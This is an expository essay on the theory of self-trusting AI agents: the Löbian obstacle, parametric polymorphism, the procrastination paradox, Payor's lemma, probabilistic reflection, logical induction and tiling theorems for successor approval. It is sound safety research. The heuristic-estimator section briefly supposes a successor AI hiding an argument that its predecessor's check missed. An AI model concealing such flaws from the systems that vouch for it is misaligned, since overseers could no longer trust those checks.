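The agents in these sequences all use slightly different theories, so two agents with the same theory still cannot trust each other. Fallenstein's post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, which sets out a different approach, notes that a program can easily approve an exact copy of itself by containing its own text and recognising that text as safe. This trick alone doesn't help with interesting self-modification, where the successor differs from its parent. Fallenstein was looking for general reasoning that would let a program recognise an endless series of its own variants as safe.

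The approach is called parametric polymorphism, a term borrowed from programming, where it describes code that works in the same way for many types of data. All the agents use one theory, K. It extends PA with a new symbol κ (kappa), which stands for some whole number that the axioms never specify. For every formula φ(κ), K has the axiom

if κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The formula may also refer to other numbers, such as the code number of a program. The diagonal lemma lets K's axioms refer to K.

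K trusts its own proofs, but each use of that trust lowers κ by one. We can show from outside, by induction, that this is safe:

- If κ is 0, the new axioms say nothing, because their condition κ > 0 fails. So every theorem of K is true when κ is 0.
- If κ is 1, the new axioms say that whenever K proves φ(κ), φ(0) is true. We have just shown this. So every theorem of K is true when κ is 1.
- If κ is 2, the new axioms say that whenever K proves φ(κ), φ(1) is true, which we have also shown.

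Continuing in this way shows that every theorem of K is true whatever number κ stands for. K proves "if κ > 0, then K is consistent", but it cannot prove κ > 0, because that is false when κ is 0. K therefore never proves outright that it is consistent.

Call a program safe for n steps if neither it nor any successor in its line does anything forbidden during the next n steps. Every program is safe for 0 steps. Suppose an agent spends each step doing something harmless and then hands over to a program q, but only if K proves "q is safe for κ steps". To approve an exact copy of itself, the agent has to prove that the copy is safe for κ steps. It can reason in K as follows:

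1. If κ = 0, the copy is safe for κ steps. *Every program is safe for 0 steps.*
2. If κ > 0, the copy does something harmless and hands over to some program q for which K proves "q is safe for κ steps". *From the copy's code.*
3. In that case, q is safe for κ − 1 steps. *By the new axiom.*
4. The copy is safe for κ steps. *One harmless step and κ − 1 safe ones make κ.*

The agent approves the copy, which can use the same proof to approve another copy. The agent can also approve a different program whenever K proves that program safe for κ steps.

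Suppose κ is 3, and the agents in the line are A, B, C and D. A takes a harmless first step and hands over to B because K proves "B is safe for κ steps", from which the axiom lets A conclude that B is safe for 2 steps. B takes one of those steps and hands over to C because K proves "C is safe for κ steps". We can rely on B being safe for 2 steps because K's theorems are also true when κ is 2, and in that case the proof about C guarantees that C is safe for 1 step. C takes that step and hands over to D, which needs to be safe for 0 steps, as every program is. So A's line is safe for 3 steps.

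A designer outside the system can replace 3 with any other number and conclude that the line is safe forever. The agent cannot draw this conclusion, because K cannot prove that κ > 0. If its successor in the register puzzle acts only on proofs in K, the agent can prove that the successor will write the right pair if κ > 0, but it cannot prove this without the condition. Its rule for accepting actions must therefore require nothing when κ is 0. "Nothing forbidden happens in the next κ steps" meets this requirement, but "somebody will refill the pump within κ steps" does not.

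Giving the agent the axiom κ > 0 would let it rely on proofs in K itself, but not on proofs by a copy that also assumes κ > 0. To trust that copy's proofs it would need κ > 1, and an agent that trusted it in turn would need κ > 2, so the countdown would return. An agent that weighs harms against benefits would also be unable to tell whether a disaster at step 100 falls within the period it cares about. Even so, parametric polymorphism keeps every agent at the same logical strength without requiring a false belief about ZF, and researchers have implemented a version of it in a theorem prover.

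### The procrastination paradox

Some trust is dangerous even when it causes no contradiction. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later still. It concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

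*Naturalistic trust among AIs* has a parable about a mathematician who claims to have proved a theorem. Her proof relies on her advisor's proof, which relies on the proof of the advisor's own advisor, and so on without end. Infinitely many people have "proved" the theorem, but nobody has given an argument for it. Löb's theorem rules this out for sound systems like PA, because each mathematician would need a stronger system than her advisor's, and the regress would end at somebody who had to prove the theorem without relying on an advisor's proof.

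In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that makes this a general limit. If each theory in an endless series of extensions of PA proves that the next is sound, then every theory in the series is unsound, because it has only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones.

The button example shows why. Suppose agent n uses theory T<sub>n</sub> and presses the button unless T<sub>n</sub> proves that some later agent will press it. T<sub>n</sub> can prove that either agent n + 1 presses the button or T<sub>n+1</sub> proves that a later agent will. In the second case, T<sub>n</sub> concludes that a later agent will press it, because T<sub>n</sub> trusts T<sub>n+1</sub>. So T<sub>n</sub> proves in both cases that some later agent will press the button. This holds for every n, so no agent presses it,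 and all these theorems are false. They are true only in models that include an extra "agent" whose number is not an ordinary whole number.

Herreshoff's conditional sequence fails this test. Its agents all wait, even though each can prove that the button will be pressed. They can prove this without contradicting themselves because they falsely believe that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. They conclude that the chain of trust ends at the agent with that number, so some agent will have to act, but the chain never actually ends.

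Fallenstein's sound sequence passes, because a sound theory can prove that a later agent will press the button only if one will. The narrower trust also doesn't cover "some later agent presses the button", because that is an existence claim. Parametric polymorphism passes too. When an agent using K considers waiting, it can prove only that "if κ > 0, the button will be pressed". It cannot remove the condition, so it presses the button itself.

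The agents that pass the test do so by refusing to leave an open-ended task to a successor of their own kind, even when the successor could do it better. Agents that reason in plain ZF do the same, and Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZF's solution to the procrastination paradox. They conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They also argue that the paradox does not depend on formal proofs, since an agent that reasons informally can fall into it if it trusts its successor enough.

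A comment on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* questions whether this is a problem. The commenter says the agents' reasoning is an induction without a base case. If the universe is finite, or the first agent builds in some ordering of successors that has to end, the button will be pressed. The commenter is right, and the argument suggests that setting a deadline would solve the problem for many tasks. If the goal is to press the button within a hundred steps, the last agent before the deadline can't pass the job on. A calculation settles whether the deadline was met, so even the narrower trust of Fallenstein's sound theories is enough for this goal. But the designer has to choose the deadline in advance, and the theorem shows that she can't avoid this by having an endless chain of sound agents trust one another completely.

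### Proving that safety proofs will exist

In May 2025 James Payor, who has also found a way for programs to cooperate on the basis of proofs without using Löb's theorem, posted a simpler construction. His *Working through a small tiling result* starts from a toy problem in which someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or, given the source code of another program Y, whether it accepts Y as its successor. The designer wants every program in every chain of successors to take the chocolate, and her own program to accept as wide a range of successors as possible.

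Payor calls the programs bots. He first calls a bot *good* if every chain of accepted successors that starts with it contains only bots that take the chocolate. So a good bot takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The natural design is a bot that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y exactly when the bot's theory proves that Y is good.

This bot can't accept a copy of itself. To prove the copy good, it would have to prove, for every Y,

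□good(Y) → good(Y)

where □ means "the bot's theory proves". This is the Löbian obstacle again. A consistent theory can't prove the statement for a bot that refuses chocolate, just as PA couldn't prove it for the pair 3 and 5.

Payor changes the definition. A bot X is now good if

X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □good(Y).

A successor no longer has to *be* good, as long as the theory proves that it is. The definition refers to itself, but only inside the box, so the diagonal lemma makes it legitimate. The revised bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when its theory proves Y good in the new sense. To accept a copy of itself, it has to prove, for every Y,

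□good(Y) → □good(Y)

which is trivial. The bot doesn't show that the proofs its copy finds will be right, only that its copy will have a proof for every successor it accepts.

The revised bot does more than recognise its own text in disguise, a possibility Payor raises, because it also accepts the original bot and every successor that the original correctly accepts. But it rejects a bot that accepts Y after finding a proof that Y is provably good. To approve that bot, it would have to prove □□good(Y) → □good(Y) for every Y, which PA also cannot prove. As Payor says, the bot still cannot trust its own theory.

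He also credits a commenter called Giles with proposing the idea thirteen years earlier. Payor's definition differs from a similar-looking criterion in the 2013 work on tiling, which accepts an action if it is provably safe, or provably provable to be safe, and so on. That criterion is the loosened rule that approved every pair in the register puzzle, because provable approval was enough by itself. Payor's definition also requires a bot to take the chocolate, so a bot that refuses isn't good, whatever anyone can prove about its successors.

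The difference also shows that Payor's method works for a rule that every agent must obey, but falls into the procrastination paradox when somebody only has to act once. Every bot must take the chocolate itself. Suppose we adapt the definition to the button by calling a bot good if it presses the button or hands over to a bot that the theory proves good. A bot that always hands over to a copy of itself is then good exactly when the theory proves that it is good. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves it good, even though the button is never pressed.

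Even in the chocolate problem, the new definition relies more heavily on the theory being sound. Suppose the bot's theory is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory proves that it proves everything, including that every Y is good. It therefore proves that any bot that takes the chocolate is good, even one that accepts every successor, and the chain may soon reach a bot that refuses. This couldn't happen under the original definition. If a bot's line of successors contained a refusal, the theory could prove that by following the line that far, so a consistent theory would never prove the bot good. The revised bot can accept its copy, but its designer has to trust more than the theory's consistency.

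Payor calls his solution brittle. It works because the problem has a place for an extra layer of proof, just before the successor starts its own search, and a less tidy problem may have no such place. Letting the bot use as many layers as it likes might amount to assuming a finite number of levels of soundness, which he expects would cause other difficulties. He would prefer a better theory of proof from which the extra layer followed naturally. He tentatively suggests that the solution works because one proof of fixed length can show that each new successor will come with its own proof, even though it can't show that future proofs of every length are sound. He admits that he can't clearly explain why this avoids Löb's theorem. On his website, Payor describes his main work in 2025 and 2026 as building better foundations for theorem proving.

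In the comments, one reader objected that a self-referring definition like Payor's usually has infinitely many solutions, so a bot using one solution would trust exact copies but not variants that use another. The reader later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem, which had stopped the original bot from accepting its copy, implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent. Each version of "good" refers to itself only through what the theory proves, so if the theory proves that two versions agree, then they do agree. Löb's theorem turns this conditional into a proof that they agree. The revised bot can therefore accept variants as well as exact copies.

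Another commenter suggested that a bot could give up certainty and accept a successor if the chance of failure started small and shrank fast enough with each generation to keep the total small. For example, if the chance is 0.1% in the first generation and halves each time, the total is at most 0.2%, however many generations there are. Payor agreed that a realistic system might need probabilities, but asked what reason the bot would have to trust them. He also expected that logic could achieve anything probabilistic reasoning can here, once somebody finds the missing pieces.

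## Trust as probability instead of proof

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if I prove φ, then φ" only if it also proves φ. Demski's November 2025 post *Comparing Payor & Löb* contrasts this with probabilistic belief. An agent can think its belief about φ is very probably accurate and still think φ very unlikely, just as a weather forecaster can be confident that her forecasts are accurate while giving rain tomorrow only a 5% chance. Demski concludes that the theorem can't apply to probabilistic reasoning.

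In the register puzzle, the parent's missing premise would become "if the successor is 99% sure that 3 and 5 are right, then they are right". This conditional is false only if the successor becomes 99% sure of a wrong answer. If the parent assigns that a probability of 0.01%, it assigns the conditional a probability of 99.99%. It can assign this probability even if it is certain that 3 and 5 are wrong.

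In the 2013 post *Probabilistic Löb theorem*, Stuart Armstrong explained why Löb's proof fails if the box means "I am at least 99% sure". The proof needs the second derivability condition, under which an agent that believes φ and believes that φ implies ψ also believes ψ. But an agent that is 99% sure of φ and 99% sure that φ implies ψ may be only 98% sure of ψ, so the condition fails. One commenter asked whether some other proof of the probabilistic theorem might still work, and another replied that none could, because a probability assignment discovered that year would violate the theorem.

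### A probability assignment that describes itself

By Tarski's theorem, the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether a language could describe its sentences' probabilities instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the probability assignment they found as a "loophole" in the theorem.

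Write p(φ) for the probability that the system actually gives φ. The language also contains a symbol P, which the system uses to talk about these probabilities. The assignment p has to be coherent, so it gives every theorem probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, and the probabilities of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" add up to that of φ. It also has to satisfy a reflection scheme, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

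if a < p(φ) < b, then p(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

If the system gives φ a probability of 0.3, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001. The system can determine its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not necessarily exactly.

That missing precision prevents a paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to P(L) < ½, or "my probability is below one half".

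- If p(L) were below ½, the system would be certain that P(L) < ½. That is L itself, so p(L) would be 1.
- If p(L) were above ½, the system would be certain that P(L) > ½, and therefore that L is false. So p(L) would be 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so p(L) is exactly ½. The scheme then makes the system certain that P(L) is within a billionth of ½. But the system gives a 50% chance that P(L) is below ½, as p(L) = ½ requires. If the system knew its probabilities exactly, it would be certain that P(L) = ½ and therefore that L is false, so p(L) would have to be 0.

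The proof that such an assignment exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used to show that games have equilibria. In outline:

1. Take any coherent assignment p.
2. Collect all the coherent assignments q that describe p correctly, meaning that whenever a < p(φ) < b, q is certain that a < P(φ) < b. At least one exists, because we can interpret the symbol P as p itself.
3. Check that this collection is well behaved. Mixing two of its members gives another member. Also, if a series of assignments approaches p, and correct descriptions of them approach some q, then q describes p correctly. This last step works only because the scheme uses < and not ≤.
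4. Kakutani's theorem then gives some p that belongs to its own collection, so p describes itself correctly.

The same proof shows that a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem fails here. Let H be a probabilistic version of Henkin's sentence, equivalent to P(H) > ½. "If P(H) > ½, then H" holds by definition, so the probabilistic Löb's theorem would give H probability 1. If p(H) = 0, however, the system assigns probability 1 to P(H) being close to 0, and therefore to H being false, which is consistent with p(H) = 0. The fixed-point proof also works using only assignments that give H probability 0, so one of them satisfies the scheme.

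The proof is not constructive. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, says that the proof shows a solution should exist, but not how to compute it. A commenter on the post objected that nobody had shown the assignment to be definable in the language, and that without a definable assignment the reflection principles "lack teeth". The objection has some force, because P is a new symbol that the scheme ties to p, whereas an agent reading its successor's code needs to reason about probabilities that a particular program calculates.

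A second limit closely resembles Gödel's. The post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that no coherent assignment can satisfy the scheme and also give positive probability to C, the general statement that the assignment is coherent and satisfies the scheme. A simple version of the argument uses a sentence M equivalent to P(M) < 1. If p(M) were below 1, the system would be certain that P(M) < 1, which is equivalent to M, so p(M) would be 1. That is a contradiction, so p(M) = 1. The system can apply the same reasoning to P and prove that if C holds, then P(M) = 1 and M is false. Since it is certain of M, it must be certain that C is false.

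Yet C is true of the assignment p. The system describes each of its probabilities correctly but denies that it does so in general, much as Herreshoff's agents reject each proposed contradiction in ZF but believe that one exists.

### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that calculates its probabilities, so statements in the language of arithmetic can refer to the program itself. The paper starts from a gap in ordinary probability theory, which covers how to learn from observations but not how to be unsure about mathematics. If φ is a true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. The laws of probability then require a reasoner to be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

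A logical inductor is an algorithm that sets prices in an imaginary market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 40 cents on day n means the inductor gives the sentence a probability of 40% that day. Meanwhile, a slow process searches for proofs and outputs theorems.

The traders in this market are programs that choose what to buy and sell quickly (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below a fixed amount while its possible profit grows without limit. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by simulating more and more traders, each with a limited budget, and finding prices every day at which the traders' combined bets can make almost no profit.

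Many useful properties follow from this one condition. For example, suppose no fast program can predict distant digits of π. If the market kept charging 15 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7", a trader could sell these shares every day and gain an average of 5 cents a share, since about a tenth of them pay out. The price must therefore approach 10 cents.

The market handles the liar-like sentence "today's price of this share is below 50 cents" in a similar way. At a price of 40 cents the sentence is true and the share pays $1, so traders profit by buying. At 60 cents it is false and they profit by selling. The price therefore moves towards 50 cents. The market avoids a paradox because traders have to change their orders gradually as prices change, so they can't all switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.

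Suppose the inductor works from the axioms of PA. If PA is sound, PA can neither prove nor refute Con, the statement that PA is consistent, and the inductor's probability for Con converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. These limited claims go far beyond what a parent in the register puzzle can establish with a short proof about a successor with limited memory, although the inductor believes them confidently instead of proving them.

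### The self-trust theorem

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. Suppose it prices φ at 40 cents today but expects the price to be 60 cents next month. A trader could buy a share for 40 cents and sell a contract for 60 cents that pays next month's share price. Next month, selling the share would raise exactly enough to pay off the contract, leaving the trader with 20 cents. If opportunities of this size kept arising, the trader would exploit the market. So the inductor's current probability must come to match its expectation of its later one.

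The self-trust theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues prove covers what the inductor would think if it learned that its later probability will be high. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence under discussion on day n, f(n) a later day, and p<sub>n</sub> a threshold such as 90%. Then

E<sub>n</sub>(1(φ<sub>n</sub>) · T<sub>n</sub>) ≳ p<sub>n</sub> · E<sub>n</sub>(T<sub>n</sub>).

Here E<sub>n</sub> is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φ<sub>n</sub>) is 1 if φ<sub>n</sub> is true and 0 otherwise. T<sub>n</sub> is 0 if the probability on day f(n) is at most p<sub>n</sub>, rises to 1 over a narrow band above p<sub>n</sub>, and stays at 1 beyond it. The sign ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by E<sub>n</sub>(T<sub>n</sub>) gives, roughly,

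P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>, given that P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) > p<sub>n</sub>) ≳ p<sub>n</sub>.

A logical inductor's current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later probability being above 90%, is about 90% or higher. The inductor doesn't need to prove the sentence or predict the reasoning that will change the probability.

Self-reference makes the narrow band necessary. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be "my probability for this sentence on day f(n) will be at most 90%". With a sharp threshold, the left side would be 0, since φ<sub>n</sub> is false whenever the later probability exceeds 90%. But the right side would be well above 0, because the later probability stays close to 90% and may well end up slightly above it. The band gives such small excesses almost no weight.

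The division also tells us little when the inductor thinks it very unlikely that its later probability will pass the threshold. Both sides of the theorem are then close to 0, and the error can be larger than either of them, so the theorem guarantees little about what the inductor would conclude if the threshold were passed. In the register puzzle, if the parent is nearly certain that its successor will never favour 3 and 5, the theorem doesn't guarantee how the parent would react to learning otherwise. This matters little for the decision to switch the successor on, which depends on how likely the bad outcome is, but it would matter to an agent whose later self reaches a conclusion that seems absurd now.

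The theorem also gives no practical bound on when the trust begins. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also say that it is not a decision-making algorithm. It spreads its computation over all mathematical sentences instead of focusing on those that matter for a decision.

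### From trusting beliefs to trusting actions

An agent could trust its later beliefs and still want to restrict its later choices, for instance because it expects to choose badly. Sam Eisenstat proved a limited tiling result for an agent built on a logical inductor. On each turn the agent chooses 0 or 1, whichever has the higher expected value, and a known formula gives the value of any infinite sequence of choices. The agent can instead hand its next k choices to another program, B, which chooses by a fast, fixed method.

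Eisenstat proved that, for any fixed number of steps k, the gain the agent expects from handing over to B shrinks to zero or becomes negative. The proof starts with one step, where the agent by definition rates its own choice at least as highly as B's. For two steps, the agent considers what it will expect after the first step, and the proof relies on its present expectation matching that later one. Repeating the argument extends the result to k steps.

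The proof requires the agent to value "I will take whatever action I choose" as highly as the best specific action. This condition can fail in a hostile environment. Suppose the agent must choose action 0 or action 1, and a machine predicts its choice and gives a reward of 1 only if it takes the other action. The agent then expects a reward of 0 from "whatever I choose" but 1/2 from each specific action, because it cannot tell which one the machine will predict.

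The proof also assumes that the agent can work out B's choices in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover a successor that looks at its surroundings before acting or thinks as hard as the agent does. These are the successors for which Fallenstein and Soares wanted abstract trust.

The argument also does not extend easily from k steps to a number of steps that grows with time. Each added step requires another approximate equality to hold, and new equalities may appear faster than the inductor learns the old ones. The agent is like someone deciding whether to swim to an island that keeps receding. She may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach it, yet stay on the shore because she can't be confident, for every stroke ahead, that she will choose to take it.

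Even with a better proof, another obstacle would remain. An agent learns how good an action is by taking it and seeing what follows. Until it rewrites its own code, it gets no evidence about rewriting, and after one rewrite it may no longer be the agent that was supposed to learn from the result.

### Knowing a choice will be good before making it

Demski and colleagues (2025, cited in later work as DHR25) sketch a tiling theorem for agents that maximise expected utility. They define trust as one agent not preferring to modify the other, given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its present situation.

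If such an agent chose its actions for every possible situation in one calculation, tiling would be almost trivial. A rewrite couldn't improve on the best complete plan, as long as the world didn't reward or punish the rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because no realistic agent can plan everything at once, and one that did would have no later decisions to trust. Their main theorem concerns agents that make each choice separately.

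Suppose the pump's planner can rewrite itself tonight so that it will set a rate of 5 tomorrow if the patient's blood test is normal. It can also leave tomorrow's choice open. The theorem says that it never strictly prefers the rewrite, and the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Forcing a rate of 5 is worth exactly as much as leaving the code alone and happening to choose 5. *The world doesn't care how the planner reaches its choice.*
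2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an action tonight and a rate tomorrow.
3. Leaving tomorrow's rate to a calculation that looks for the best combination is worth at least as much as that combination. *Demski and colleagues call this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax".*
4. Tomorrow's planner will in fact choose the rate that such a calculation would recommend. *The planner knows its own decision rule, and its separate choices fit together.*

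Line 4 requires a fit between choices that not every agent has. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and presses again. It wins $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it believes that its other choice is probably red, it will press red, even though pressing green twice would win more, so it would have a good reason to rewrite itself.

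Line 3 is harder to accept. The planner doesn't need to know which rate it will choose tomorrow, but it must not underestimate how good the choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They admit that this requirement comes close to violating the Vingean principle, that a parent should not have to predict what its successor will do. A person who trusts her doctor expects a sensible prescription without expecting to know beforehand exactly how much good it will do.

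The theorem also lets the planner rewrite only one later choice at a time, and it uses expectations about the agent's own expectations. The self-describing probability assignment of 2013 could supply those, but no program can compute it. Logical induction is computable, but UDT relies on what the agent believed before it learned anything, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues list repairs to logical induction that they conjecture would be enough, though they call even the improved theorem they hope for "woefully unrealistic".

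*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to weaken the assumption in line 3 by allowing the planner's estimate of its later choice to be wrong by up to ε. The other steps of the proof don't increase this error, so the planner can prefer a rewrite by at most ε. The paper then uses a learning agent that tests its estimates against the rewards it receives, and argues that the agent's average error over all rounds so far shrinks to zero. The paper does not appear to have been peer reviewed, and several steps depend on conditions that Demski and colleagues conjectured but did not prove.

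Even if the proof is correct, a vanishing average is a weak guarantee for safety. If the planner made a fatal change on day 1, day 10, day 100 and so on, it would have made only seven by day 1,000,000. The average would go to zero even though the fatal changes never stopped. An average is more useful where mistakes are small and the agent can recover from them.

The main version of the result also assumes that what the agent does in one situation is no evidence of what it will do in another. *Tiling Without Omniscience* gives an example of what can go wrong without this assumption. Action A is worth 0.9 if a later choice is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better either way. But if taking A is a sign that the later choice will be bad, and taking B is a sign that it will be good, the agent expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B. One proposal for dropping the independence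 assumption requires the agent to explore, trying options even when they look worse. That may be acceptable in a game, but it is hard to recommend when the options include rewriting a safety system.

### Why Demski turned away from Löb

One reason Demski gave in 2024 for leaving the Löbian approach was that probabilistic tiling results could apparently be strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions". The suspicion is understandable, because the logical constructions need an endless series of slightly different theories, a number κ that no agent can prove positive, or an extra layer of proof in the right place. An agent that maximises expected value needs none of these to accept a successor that is probably reliable. Demski also thinks that maximising expected value describes agents better than a search for proofs.

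His results so far replace logical tricks with strong assumptions about what an agent knows about itself, so the change of approach has not yet produced a buildable design. In *Coherent Care*, he writes that he has many ideas for his next tiling theorem but has struggled to settle on an achievable step. *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) records his work on one of these ideas, Garrabrant's suggestion that separate instances of a UDT agent might communicate.

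Demski has since moved further from the original problem. In *Abram Demski*, his page for the research training programme MATS, he says he has given less priority to perfecting decision theory and wants to model something closer to what happens at the leading AI companies. He now imagines two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress, and asks when the first should trust the second. The self-trust theorem doesn't answer this, because it covers only an inductor's trust in its own later prices. An inductor has no similar guarantee about another inductor that started from different beliefs and may have run for much longer.

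### Payor's lemma

Demski still expects Löb-like reasoning to matter for cooperation between agents, where he hopes to replace Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor. Under this lemma, if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar, 2023) gives the short proof, in which each line is a theorem of the system.

1. x → (□x → x). *True of any x.*
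2. □x → □(□x → x). *From line 1, by D1 and D2.*
3. □(□x → x) → x. *The assumption.*
4. □x → x. *From lines 2 and 3.*
5. □(□x → x). *From line 4, by D1.*
6. x. *From lines 3 and 5.*

Unlike Löb's proof, this one uses no self-referring sentence and doesn't need the third derivability condition, □φ → □□φ.

In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski calls □x "belief" in x, □x → x "reliability", and □(□x → x) "trust", since it means belief in reliability. In these terms, Löb's theorem is that trust in x implies belief in x. Payor's lemma is that if trust in x provably implies x, then x is provable.

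Trust can make cooperation happen, as when two copies of FairBot cooperate through Löb's theorem. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy, but defects against a program that always cooperates. Critch's strategy based on Payor's lemma works for a group. Each program cooperates if it can prove □E → E, where E is "everyone in the group cooperates". This means proving that if E is provable, then E is true. Together the programs' rules give □(□E → E) → E, so by the lemma they all cooperate.

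Demski objects that cooperation through Löb's theorem is fragile. Two agents may fail to cooperate because their proof systems differ in strength, even if each thinks that both systems are probably sound. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proposes a version that tolerates uncertainty. There, □x means "I give x a probability above c", for some fixed c such as 90%. Line 2 still works because line 1 is a theorem. Whenever x logically implies y, y is at least as probable as x, so if x passes the threshold, y does too. Löb's proof needs to combine two beliefs that are each only probable, which is how the 99% became 98%.

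Demski left open whether his axioms are consistent when the agent has to give contradictions probability 0. Without that requirement they are trivially consistent, because an agent could give every sentence probability 1, including contradictions. Kumar argued that the self-describing assignment of 2013 satisfies the necessary rules, but his argument assumed that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski replied with a counterexample, the sentence M equivalent to P(M) < 1, which has probability 1 but is neither provable nor true. Kumar later added a note calling the framing of his post "somewhat confused", though he stood by some of its core intuitions.

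A comment on Kumar's post considers programs that follow the cooperative rule only most of the time. If each of three programs cooperates with a probability of at least 90%, all three cooperate with a probability of at least 70%, and the argument can still work with a lower threshold. Demski points out that this version proves only that the programs will assign a high probability to their cooperation, whereas the original lemma proves that they cooperate. An observer who wants to rely on the new version must therefore also believe that the programs' probabilities are reliable.

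Like Löb's theorem, the lemma is useful only for things that agents can make true by acting. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* adds that an agent should be selective even about those. An agent that causes a disaster because it believes the disaster is coming has made its belief reliable, but it would have done better to resist.

### Estimates that a new argument can overturn

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, has suggested a different kind of reasoner that might trust itself. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical statement and a set of informal arguments about it, and returns an estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Unlike a proof checker, it gives an answer even when no one has supplied a proof, and it revises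 that answer when it receives another argument.

The estimator's main rule is to treat two things as unrelated until it finds a reason to connect them. Mathematicians use this rule to estimate how many primes x up to N have another prime at x + 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)<sup>2</sup>, which gives about N/(ln N)<sup>2</sup> such pairs. The two are connected, for example because x + 2 is odd whenever x is odd, and including all the known connections raises the estimate by about 30%. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but the estimator would give this a probability close to 1.

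The case for self-trust is that an estimator would not have to prove its own reliability. It would only need to have no reason to expect its later guesses to be wrong in a particular direction, whereas a proof that PA is consistent has to rule out every possible contradiction. In 2024 Christiano and others at the center argued that an ideal estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, so that its estimate of "the true value minus my estimate" is always zero. Similarly, a logical inductor does not predict that its price will rise or fall.

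However, an estimator can meet this standard and be badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues apply the same reasoning to pairs x and x + 1. It again predicts about N/(ln N)<sup>2</sup> pairs of primes, and gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The estimator's probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for the possibility of a missed argument. An AI system that vouched for its successor in this way would have the same weakness, and the successor might be able to hide the argument that the system missed.

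Christiano and colleagues also expect valid arguments to sometimes make an estimate worse, since an argument may reveal only one of two errors that had been cancelling out. They list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but they know of no estimator that has all six.

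## What verified proof checkers show about the missing self-proof

Heuristic estimators are still only a proposal, but mathematicians and engineers use theorem provers every day to check long proofs about numbers, microchips and operating systems. Provers are also the best practical test of how Gödel's theorem limits a system that checks its own reasoning. Several groups have tried to prove a prover sound, in some cases using the prover itself.

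### The kernel

A prover such as Lean, HOL4 or Coq (now called Rocq) is a large program that lets the user write a proof in a convenient language, searches for missing steps, and translates the result into a long proof in a very simple language. A small part of the prover, the kernel, then accepts or rejects this proof. If a bug in the search produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects the proof. The search can therefore be as complicated as its programmers like, and can even be done by a language model that nobody understands.

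This concentrates trust in a short program. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) puts the kernel of the prover HOL Light at about 400 lines. HOL Light represents theorems as a special type of object in its programming language, and only the kernel's rules of inference can create one, so a faulty proof-search program can fail to find a theorem but can't produce a false one.

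Davis and Myreen list three things that a user of a prover still has to believe:

- the logic is sound;
- the kernel's source code follows the logic; and
- the runtime, the software that executes this code, executes it correctly.

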